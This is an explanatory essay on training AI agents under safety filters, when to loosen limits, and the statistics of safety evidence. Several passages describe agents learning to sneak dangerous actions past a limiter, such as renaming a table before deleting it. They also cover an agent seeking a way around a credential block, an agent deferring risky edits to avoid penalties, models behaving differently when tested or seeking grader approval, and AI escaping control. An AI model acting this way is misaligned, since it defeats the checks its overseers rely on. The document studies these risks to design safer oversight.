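With a small penalty, the drone relied on the filter so heavily that it could hardly fly the course without it. With w = 10, its average score was the same with or without the filter, although the scores without it varied widely. The score does not count broken limits, but every version of the drone broke some once the filter was off, and larger penalties only made this less frequent. During training, the filter cut the share of steps that broke a limit from 83% to about 0.2%.

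Penalising the agent for interventions also gives it an incentive to get dangerous actions past the limiter. If the limiter recognises temporary tables by their names, for example, the agent might learn to rename a table before deleting it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this risk depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms ignore changes to their actions, while others learn to avoid changes that reduce their reward. A designer worried about circumvention may therefore prefer an algorithm that ignores interventions, but an agent trained with it will also learn less from them.

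Another remedy is to train on the action that was actually carried out. When the shield makes the agent delete the temporary files instead of the table, the training data credit the reward to deleting the temporary files. This works only with algorithms that can learn from actions their current policy did not choose. Others, such as the widely used PPO, have to record the action the agent proposed. The data also contain nothing about the blocked action, so if the agent starts out overestimating the value of deleting the table, no experience will correct that estimate.

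An experiment with a simulated racing car shows that this remedy can reduce violations without eliminating them. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained neural networks to copy an expert driving program. The expert broke the safety limits, which were mostly the edges of the track, in 31 of 120 runs, and a filter eliminated these violations. But a network trained on the filtered expert's actions still broke the limits in 6.7% of runs when it drove without a filter, compared with 15.3% for a network trained on the unfiltered expert's actions. The copying is never exact, and a small error near the edge of the track can put the car over it.

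It is therefore better to record both actions, the executed one with its real reward and the blocked one with a penalty. Dey and colleagues do this with a shield that learns from the agent's own failures. It stores each blocked action, and a second policy trains on these records together with the ordinary ones. The main policy then copies the second policy where the shield intervened and otherwise stays as it was. On one version of a moon-landing task, 24% of episodes failed with this method, compared with 42% for PPO with a penalty for violations. The difference was smaller on a task where a cart balances a pole, with 51% failing compared with 54%. The shield started with no knowledge, so the agent still had to fail before the shield could block similar actions.

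These experiments used robots, vehicles and games. With a language-model agent, the refusal can also include an explanation. A bare "permission denied" looks like any other technical fault, and the PocketOS agent responded to a credential mismatch by looking for a way around it. It would be more useful to tell the agent that the table has no backup and that the monthly accounts depend on it, and to direct the agent to look for temporary files or pass the ticket to an engineer. The explanation may change what the agent does next on that ticket, but it will affect later tickets only if the company adds the exchange to the training data or to notes that the agent reads each time.

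The company can also run the blocked action on a copy of the system. If the agent deletes the table there and the accounts then fail, the training data will include the actual consequence, which gives the agent more information than a fixed penalty would. The copy has to include whatever depends on the table, and the test has to run long enough for the damage to appear. A test that only checks whether the disk has space again would count the deletion as a success. If a monthly report uses the table, the engineers would also have to run the month-end jobs on the copy.

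### When filtering costs no performance

The lost lesson matters much less if the limiter is there to stay. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that an agent that trains under a suitable filter can, in the long run, do as well as the best policy that never fails. "Never" here means with probability 1, so the result concerns the strictest kind of constraint and not a limit on average cost. The proof makes four main assumptions:

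- The filter is perfect. It changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever, and it leaves every other action alone.
- Every training episode starts inside that region.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time, and the rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The same filter stays on after training.

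The filter does not change safe actions, so an agent under the filter can still follow the best safe policy. Every action that passes the filter is safe, so the agent cannot do better than that policy. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best safe policy's result. Any learning algorithm that would reach the best policy in an ordinary problem will also reach the best safe policy here, and the agent will not fail once along the way.

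The first half of the argument fails if the filter is too strict. In the volcano example, a filter that also banned the square beside the crater would leave only the eight-move detour, so the agent could never learn the four-move route, however long it trained. The theorem also gives no guarantee about how long training will take.

Most importantly for staged limits, the theorem describes the policy and the filter together. In the full-disk example, an agent that proposes deleting the table every time is optimal by this standard, because the shield turns each proposal into the best safe action. The theorem can apply within a single stage, while the filter stays fixed, but it does not guarantee that a policy optimal in one stage will be safe after the next gate, when the filter allows more.

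Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They built two filters. One used a neural network to judge whether an action was safe. The other simulated the action followed by the fallback and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop.

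The filter that simulated a safe stop allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The neural filter allowed some because it was only approximate, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods. Agents with either filter finished with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the agent with the safe-stop filter also learned fastest. Going faster there earns more reward but makes hitting the wall more likely, so the filter prevented a lot of wasted exploration.

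The figure of zero covers only violations while the car was learning its task. The fallback was trained separately in a simulator, and the filter could check for a safe stop because stopping is always safe for this car. A company's software rarely has a state in which stopping is always safe. For example, an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave the service unusable.

### Policies that work with the filter

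A policy trained without a filter can perform badly when one is added. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied this with four-legged robots playing a touchdown game on a field about five metres long. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The game has one version in which each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and another in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

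Their method first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with the filter on, and keeps the filter on during matches. They compared this with four methods that train a single policy to be both safe and successful, and then added the same filter to those policies only for the matches. The table gives the percentage of games won.

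| Training method | Even game, no filter | Even game, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Penalty for each violation | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| Filter in training and matches | – | 76.5 | – | 77.5 |

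In the even game, adding the filter made the other four policies safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attack and defence game, the win rates of three of the four fell by between 10 and 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter often interrupted their play. The policies trained with the filter had learned to avoid unnecessary interventions.

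They learned this without any penalty for interventions. In a fast game, the robot loses time and position when it is interrupted, so it already has a reason to avoid interruptions. The full-disk agent has no such reason because its shield does the job for it. If the shield instead passed the ticket to an engineer and the agent earned no reward, proposing the deletion would be worth no more than closing the ticket, and training would gradually eliminate such proposals. So a fallback that completes the task well can keep the agent from learning, and a company that wants it to learn may be better off with one that is safe but earns the agent no reward.

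Because the filter was a learned approximation, robots that trained with it still broke a rule in about one in ten games of the even version. In real matches against a person, the attacking robot scored in seven out of ten trials, compared with five out of ten for the best alternative. That difference is too small to be strong evidence, though it is consistent with the simulations.

### What happens when the limiter goes away

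An agent that learns with a limiter, or shield, may not learn to do well without it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an experiment with a two-player version of Snake, in which the agent could win by cutting off its opponent. When the shield was off during play, an agent trained without it won 870 of 1,000 games, while an agent trained with it won only 698. A penalty of 100 points for each blocked action during training raised this to 776. When the shield was on during play, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games.

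The penalty's timing may explain why it helped only partly. The shield blocks an action that could lead to a collision some moves later, so the agent gets the penalty well before the danger becomes obvious. An unshielded agent gets its penalty at the collision, which makes the cause easier to learn.

Removing the shield gradually lets the agent make some of the mistakes it was previously stopped from making. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents trained in six small grid worlds, with the shield on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. The shield was then either switched off completely or kept on with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so that the agent sometimes experienced the result of an action the shield would have blocked. During training, agents averaged 1,867 violations with the sudden change, 27 with the gradual change,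 and 3,153 if they never had a shield. After training, the agents with the gradual change committed five violations and those with the sudden change committed 502.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) tries the reverse order in simulation. Its agent starts without a shield and gets full protection after 30 episodes in one environment and 60 in another. Both approaches deliberately allow some mistakes, so neither would be acceptable for irreversible deletions. If a shield ignored one in a hundred of those deletions, the company would eventually lose a table.

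Cao and Borrelli aim to make the policy itself safer, so that it can run without a filter. After each training step that makes the network more like the expert, up to eight more steps pull its actions towards the nearest safe ones. Without a filter, the resulting racing policies broke the safety limits in 7 of 720 runs, or 1%, and their lap times were as good as those of policies trained by ordinary copying. When a safety penalty was added to the copying objective instead, policies still broke the limits in 5.8% of runs with the best weight they found.

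The method's mathematical guarantee covers only situations in the training data, and the racing task did not meet its conditions. Dangerous situations were too rare; the filter corrected only about 6% to 7.5% of the actions in the safety steps. The improvement came mainly from the data, because the safety steps changed which situations the car encountered as it gathered new examples by driving. A new network trained by plain copying broke the limits in 13 of 360 runs when it learned from the data of a run with safety steps, and in 110 when it learned from the data of an ordinary run. Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter as a backup. A 1% failure rate is impressive for a racing car in simulation, but at that rate an agent that handles 200 tickets a week would fail on two of them.

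Limits on human learners can also postpone mistakes. Graduated driver licensing in the United States first gives teenagers a restricted licence, often with limits on night driving and young passengers, and lifts the restrictions later. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) found that the strongest programmes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers, but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds.

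One possible explanation is that the restrictions kept young drivers from gaining experience they needed later. Another is that some teenagers waited until they were 18, when the restrictions no longer applied in most states, and so began with no staged practice. The comparison between states cannot show how much each contributed. Only the first explanation would apply to a software agent, because an agent cannot skip the early stages by waiting.

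### Keeping the limiter or planning to remove it

The company therefore has to decide whether each limiter will ever be removed. The ban on deleting data without a backup can stay, so the agent does not need to become safe without it. If the ban is narrow enough to allow harmless deletions, it should reduce performance only slightly. The company should still record attempts and penalise the agent for them, because each one would succeed if the ban failed. A falling number of attempts is a good sign, provided that the engineers also check for deletions in a form the ban does not block.

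The approval prompt for production changes is different because the company hopes to relax it one day. The agent has to learn from the changes that engineers reject, so the training data have to include what it originally proposed. Suppose the agent submits 20 production changes in a week. Engineers approve 17, reject and rewrite the other three, and all 20 work. If the data include only the final results, the agent gets credit for three changes it got wrong, and the company will see a 100% success rate when the agent's own rate was 85%.

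When an engineer rewrites the agent's change, the company should store both versions and the reason for the difference. It can then run the agent's version on a copy of the service and base the reward on what happens. The penalty for a rejected change should be modest, or the agent could learn to put off risky edits, as Cursor's Composer did.

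## How much evidence is needed before a limit is loosened

To know when it can stop requiring the engineer's approval for the agent's production changes, the company first has to decide what counts as a failure and how many failures it can accept. It defines a failure as a proposed change that would harm users if it went live, and it wants fewer than one in 1,000 proposed changes to be failures. It checks approved changes by looking at what happened afterwards, and rejected ones by running the agent's version on a copy of the service. Some failures take time to appear, so the company waits until the month's accounts have closed before it counts a billing change as harmless.

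Suppose the agent has taken on more work since its early weeks, and half of its 40 tickets a day now need a production change. At 20 changes a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means one failure about every ten weeks.

### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, and suppose that changes fail independently of one another. The probability of n changes in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails once in 1,000 changes on average has a 90% chance of getting through 100 changes without a failure, a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 and a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. A clean record of 100 changes is therefore very weak evidence that an agent fails less often than once in 1,000, because an agent that fails at that rate would usually achieve it too.

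A gate with 95% confidence is long enough that an agent right at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. In reverse, n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n. To support a rate below one in 1,000, the agent needs about 3,000 changes without a failure. That takes 150 working days, or seven months, at 20 changes a day, and almost three years at 20 production changes a week.

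If one failure occurs, the gate has to cover more changes. The probability of at most one failure in n changes is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), which falls to 5% at about 4,740 changes.

| Failures allowed | Changes needed | Working days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 237 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 315 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 388 |

A 95% gate will pass an agent that is not good enough at most 5% of the time. But an agent that has passed is not necessarily 95% likely to be good enough. If nearly all the agents tested are bad, most of those that pass may be bad too.

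The gate also holds back good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 changes is ten times better than required, but it has only a 74% chance of making 3,000 changes without a failure. If the company decides in advance to use the longer gate that allows one failure, this agent passes 92% of the time, but the gate takes 87 days longer.

### Trying again after a failure

Suppose the agent fails the gate and the company starts again with a fresh batch of 3,000 changes. An agent right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each batch, so over ten batches its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The same applies if each batch tests a new version of the agent and none is good enough.

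Extending a batch has a milder version of this effect. If the company plans for 3,000 changes, sees one failure and then extends the batch to 4,740, the chance of wrongly passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. A second extension, to 6,300, raises it to 9.4%.

One remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% among them. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, which requires about 5,300 clean changes per attempt. A sequential test is usually more convenient because it lets the company check the record after every change.

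The test keeps a score that compares two possible failure rates, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The score starts at 1. A clean change is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. A failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it divides the score by ten. The agent passes when the score reaches 20. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 or higher has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however long the test runs.

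If there are no failures, the score reaches 20 after about 3,330 changes, roughly three weeks later than the fixed gate. Each failure adds about 2,560 clean changes to the number needed. The company must not reset the score to 1 after a failure, because that would give the agent another 5% chance of passing by luck.

### Evidence from an earlier version

The zero-failure rule assumes that p stays the same, but a learning agent changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the same problem with software repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the repaired program might be. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Training can change an agent's behaviour in many places at once, so the agent's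 old record is at least as doubtful after an update as a program's is after a repair.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies to the agent as it is now. In this design, an agent does not automatically keep its permissions after an update that affects the grounds for them.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the version going through the gate and train a copy in the meantime. When the copy replaces the frozen version, the count restarts at zero. This is safe but slow. Cursor releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, and at that pace each version of the ticket-fixing agent would complete at most a handful of production changes.

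Discounting the old evidence is a compromise between counting it in full and discarding it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate a discount for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because the share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%. The method uses the worst case for everything the assessor has not specified. As a result, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as about 120 clean summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car itself stays the same, so the company cannot simply apply this ratio to a retrained agent.

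*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a new version of the car. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which under the paper's assumptions is just enough to support the safety claim. The new version needs no more miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and with 80% confidence about 170 million. The last figure is higher than 69 million because the old version also had strong evidence from before the road tests, and the calculation does not assume the same for the new one.

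The company can also replay old tickets. If it has stored 3,000 tickets and a copy of the systems as they were, it can test each new version in days rather than months. The agent must not have trained on those tickets, or it may just remember the answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a second article that looks back at their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but the result then depends on whether the simulation is accurate and the program that judges the results is correct.

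### Changes that fail together

Twenty production changes in a day may all be versions of the same change, such as a new setting for 20 similar services. If the setting is right for one, it is probably right for all, so the 20 clean results provide little more evidence than one. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn that independence is "only approximate, at best" even for successive decisions by a car's safety monitor.

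A standard correction for batches of m changes is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how strongly the outcomes in a batch are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all the same). With batches of 20 and ρ = 0.1, 3,000 changes count as only about 1,030 independent ones, which supports a failure rate below one in 345. With ρ = 1, they count as 150 and support a rate below one in 50.

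The company cannot estimate ρ from a record without failures, but it could use engineers' past mistakes or the agent's smaller errors, such as failed tests. It could also count each batch once and make sure that the trials cover different services, kinds of ticket and times of the month.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies how to draw cautious conclusions when tests may depend on each other. In one of its results for self-driving cars, confidence in a limit on the failure rate can grow towards certainty even if the record contains failures. This may be because scattered failures are evidence that the trials do not all succeed or fail together.

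### Easy cases in the sample

Suppose that 2,970 of the 3,000 changes are routine and the other 30 alter the structure of a database. The agent never fails on routine changes but fails on one in 20 database changes. Its overall failure rate is one in 2,000, which meets the company's target, and it has a 21% chance of completing all 3,000 changes without a failure.

Once the approval prompt is removed, colleagues may start giving the agent more database work, which is harder. If database changes rise from 1% to 10% of its work, the overall failure rate becomes one in 200, or one failure every two weeks, even though the agent is no worse than before.

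The remedy is to count each kind of change separately. Thirty database changes without a failure are evidence only that the failure rate is below about one in ten. At one such change every five days, the agent would need nearly 60 years to make 3,000. The company can therefore drop the approval requirement for routine changes first and keep it for database changes.

The company can also test the agent on more hard cases than it would normally meet. If the agent replayed 300 past database changes on a copy of the database without a failure, that would support a failure rate below one in 100 for that kind of task. To get the overall failure rate, the company multiplies the rate for each kind of task by that kind's share of the real work and adds the results. Importance sampling applies the same idea to rare dangers in driving tests, but Salako and Muhammad point out that such methods typically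 need detailed data or a validated simulation.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, choose hard cases by drawing two boundaries around the situations that a simulated agent handles safely, one strict and one lenient. Situations between the two are only tentatively unsafe, so the method generates more of them for the agent to train on. This narrowed the uncertainty about the agent's failure rate much more effectively than random disturbances or random exploration did. For the ticket-fixing agent, the equivalent cases might be tickets on which experienced engineers disagree.

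### Rare and severe harm

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to road deaths, the most serious harm in driving and also the rarest. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

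Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. In a mailing list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure silly because it assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years.

Jones is right about the fleet, but a larger fleet also exposes more people to cars not yet shown to be safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem as circular, because the uncertainty about safety that only large-scale deployment can resolve is itself a reason not to deploy.

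When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project later became Waymo, whose own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in about 183 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected for average human drivers in the same areas. They were involved in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the expected 58 or so. These differences are too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

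The same data are not enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95% confidence, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo therefore says it has not driven enough to judge deaths separately.

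Smaller parts of the data provide even weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so a fleet no safer than those drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, so it gives no evidence about freeways or winter roads. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only roads that Waymo has already mapped. The total also combines many software releases, so it cannot show that the latest one is safe. Waymo approves each release through a separate process and later uses the crash data to check whether that process is working.

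### What testing alone cannot show

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument concerned even stricter requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Suppose a system has run for T hours without a failure and the assessor knows nothing else about it. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours without a failure is:

T / (T + t)

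A system that has run for a given time without a failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. For example, 1,000 hours without a failure give an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the assessor would first have to watch the system run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't close the gap. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

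Testing can support moderate claims, and Littlewood and Strigini stress in their 2011 article that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what it can support. The limit depends on how much testing is feasible for the system. For the ticket-fixing agent, testing can feasibly support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 for routine changes. But if the company would accept the loss of data that has no backup only once in a million tickets, testing that claim would take three million tickets without a loss, or nearly 290 years at 200 tickets a week. The company cannot gather that evidence at a gate, which is another reason to keep the ban on deleting such data.

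### What earlier evidence adds

An assessor usually knows something about a system before the test begins. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with the test results. It normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that statement.

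After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below the required limit p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In the worst case, a good agent only just meets the target ε, and a bad one is only just worse than the limit p, which makes it hardest to detect. For the ticket-fixing agent, let ε be one in 10,000 and p one in 1,000. The table gives the number of clean changes needed for 95% confidence.

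| Confidence before the gate (θ) | Clean changes needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 42 |
| 80% | 1,730 | 87 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 164 |
| 10% | 5,710 | 286 |

Here the 95% is the probability that the agent is good enough, unlike in the zero-failure rule. Strong prior evidence can shorten the gate by more than two thirds, but weak prior evidence makes it longer than 3,000 changes. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. They assumed a target a hundred times safer than human drivers and calculated that, to show they are at least as safe as humans, the cars must drive 69 million miles if prior confidence is 90% and 476 million if it is 10%. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million.

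The company therefore has to justify its figure for θ. It might rely on thorough checks of the automatic rollback, on tests with old tickets, or on the record of earlier versions. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the last of these. If n earlier products all met the target and the assessor knows nothing else, the next one will meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the company would need eight earlier versions that all met the target. This estimate is probably too generous, because the new version may differ from the others in some important way.

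A small chance that a system is unsafe can account for most of its expected risk. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but the other 10% have one on one flight in a hundred. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight. Almost all of that risk comes from the unsafe 10%, so more evidence that the good models are excellent would hardly change it.

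An assessor can avoid the circular problem by approving only a limited period of operation at a time. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much future operation a clean record can justify. If the assessor starts out 82% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, a clean record gives 95% confidence that it will operate safely for the same length of time again. If the initial confidence is 92%, the same 95% applies to a period five times as long.

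Engineers might be 82% confident that a short rollback program has no dangerous faults, but nobody could reasonably be that confident about a language-model agent. After 100 successful rollbacks, the engineers could rely on the program for the next 100 and then reassess. If the company adds more agents, it will use up those 100 rollbacks sooner. In Bishop and colleagues' example with 92% initial confidence, a year of safe operation justifies five more years of operation if the fleet stays the same size, but only about a year and a half if it keeps growing at a constant rate.

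### Cheaper sources of evidence

The company can start collecting evidence before the agent has any access to production. In shadow running, the agent proposes a change for each ticket while an engineer does the actual work, and the company compares the proposal with the engineer's change. This puts no users at risk, and the agent can propose changes for hard tickets it is not yet allowed to handle.

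In shadow running, the agent's proposed fix for a ticket may differ from the one actually made. This is not necessarily a failure, since a ticket may have several good fixes. Salako and Muhammad discuss a similar problem with a car's safety monitor. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. For a ticket, the company can test the agent's proposal on a copy of the system. Shadow running also assumes that the agent would propose the same changes if they were going to be applied, but some agents behave differently when they are being tested.

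While the approval prompt is in place, engineers' reviews provide evidence without extra work, but reviewers miss some harmful changes. Suppose they catch 80% of them, and the rest cause damage that nobody traces back to the agent. A record of 3,000 changes with no failures found then supports a true failure rate below one in 800, and the company would need about 3,750 such changes to support a rate below one in 1,000. The company can measure how often reviewers miss harmful changes by adding some that it knows are harmful, as long as the system blocks them from going live.

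Counts of interventions are hard to interpret. A fall in rejected changes may mean the agent has improved, or that tired engineers are approving more. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers can use the trend in human takeovers of self-driving cars for planning, but should not extrapolate it to make safety claims. The count also combines necessary interventions with false alarms, and it leaves out dangerous actions that the limiter missed. Salako and Muhammad found that when a log omits the kind of error, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The company should therefore record whether each intervention was necessary, and check a sample of approved changes for dangerous ones.

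Near misses are events that caused no harm but easily could have, such as a faulty change that the automatic rollback reversed before any user noticed. They are more common than harm, so the company can measure their rate much sooner. Suppose there is one failure for every 20 near misses. To support a failure rate below one in 1,000, the company would only have to show that near misses occur on fewer than one change in 50, which takes 150 changes without a near miss, or about eight days.

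This shortcut depends on the ratio of one in 20. If the true ratio is one in five, the same record supports only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 250. Training can also change the ratio. If the company penalises the agent for every rollback, the agent may learn to avoid the errors that trigger one while still making less noticeable errors, like the one in the invoices. A run of near misses is therefore a good reason to keep a limit in place, but the company needs more evidence than an absence of near misses before loosening it.

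## When good behaviour under limits does not predict behaviour without them

A gate measures the agent under one set of limits, and the company uses the result to predict what the agent will do under a looser set. The prediction can fail because the old limits kept the agent away from situations it will now meet. It can also fail because the agent behaved well only while someone was checking, which is harder to repair.

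### Situations the agent has never met

Suppose the ticket-fixing agent makes 3,000 changes to the shared test systems without a failure, and the company then gives it access to production. A month later, the payment service stops responding. The agent has fixed many stuck services on the test systems by restarting them, which takes 20 seconds and always works because hardly anyone is using those systems. In production, thousands of customers' apps have been retrying their payments since the fault began. When the agent restarts the service, all these requests arrive at once and the service stops again. The agent keeps restarting it, and each restart cuts off the few payments that were going through.

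The agent's record was accurate, but it contained no production outages, so the 3,000 clean changes support no claim about outages at all.

A limiter can also create such a gap by cutting bad episodes short. If an automatic rollback reverses every faulty release within five minutes, the agent never has to work on a service that has been failing for an hour. Similarly, if the designer of the slippery grid world raises the shield's threshold from 0.001 to 0.01, the agent can walk along row 3, where before it could only step away from the lava.

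An agent working within limits can earn as much reward from a bad rule as from a good one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, which worked as long as the coin was on the right. On the test systems, the rules "restart whatever is stuck" and "find out why it is stuck" are just as hard to tell apart.

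Engineers can supply the missing situations by replaying last year's outages with the recorded traffic and by running the agent in shadow mode during real ones. If there were only six outages last year, this will provide little evidence, so engineers should stay in charge of outages, as they do of database changes, after they stop approving routine work.

### Behaving well for the sake of approval

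As long as an engineer reviews every production change, the agent can earn reward by proposing changes that work or changes that engineers approve. These are the same changes if the engineers catch every bad one, but they differ when the engineers miss one or the company stops reviewing changes.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores or checks the model, such as an automated scorer in training or a monitor in use. Earning a lot of reward is not enough to make a model reward-seeking. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other objective, since both will behave the same way under supervision.

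More trials do not help the company distinguish such an agent from a sound one. By Bayes' rule:

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × P(clean record | approval-seeking agent) / P(clean record | sound agent)

If both agents are equally likely to produce a clean record, the ratio is 1. A company that thought one competent agent in ten was an approval-seeker would have to think the same after 3,000 or even 30,000 clean changes.

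Training against the problem may not remove it either. When the company penalises a bad change, the agent may learn to make better changes, or it may only learn that engineers reject this sort of change. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model gets full reward if it predicts its grader correctly, so nothing in the training discourages this strategy.

### Generalisation without room for mistakes

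The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general argument in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He is concerned with AI systems capable enough to escape human control for good. His central difficulty, "generalization without room for mistakes", rests on four premises:

1. At some point, safety depends on what the system chooses. Its designers expose it to options that would let it cause a catastrophe, and rely on it to reject them.
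2. The designers cannot safely test whether it will, because the only exact test is to offer it the real option.
3. Their evidence therefore has to come from inputs that are safe to test, and they have to infer from these how the system will behave on the dangerous ones.
4. If they infer wrongly, they may not get a second attempt.

Even after a method succeeds on the first dangerous inputs, each later move to a new set of dangerous inputs must also succeed. However, earlier successes are evidence that the method works, and a powerful system that is safe can help prepare the next move.

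Carlsmith does not think these premises make the task hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Engineers have also got some hard things right on the first critical attempt, such as the moon landing. And the system doesn't have to behave well on every conceivable dangerous input, only on those it will meet.

He worries that several other problems make the inference harder. Evaluators may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad even on safe inputs, and so may reward lies or cheating that they fail to detect. Even when they can tell, they may be unable to train the good behaviour reliably. Some safe inputs are impractical to test, such as tasks that take many months to complete. The system may actively work against the tests. Nobody understands its internal workings well enough to predict its behaviour from them.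 The shortage of safe inputs also gets worse as systems improve, because a more capable system finds dangerous options in more places. A system that is very good at hacking, for example, may be unsafe to run behind ordinary security.

Carlsmith acknowledges that how far flawed training leads to disaster is an open question. A system that learned to cheat on its tasks might keep doing so and never attempt anything worse.

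Much depends on the second premise, which seems not to hold for the ticket-fixing agent. The company can let the agent delete tables on a copy of the database and see what it does. But that test is informative only if the agent behaves the same way on the copy as on the real database. Whether models behave the same way in tests as in real work is an empirical question that researchers have begun to answer.

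### Whether training makes models follow the grader

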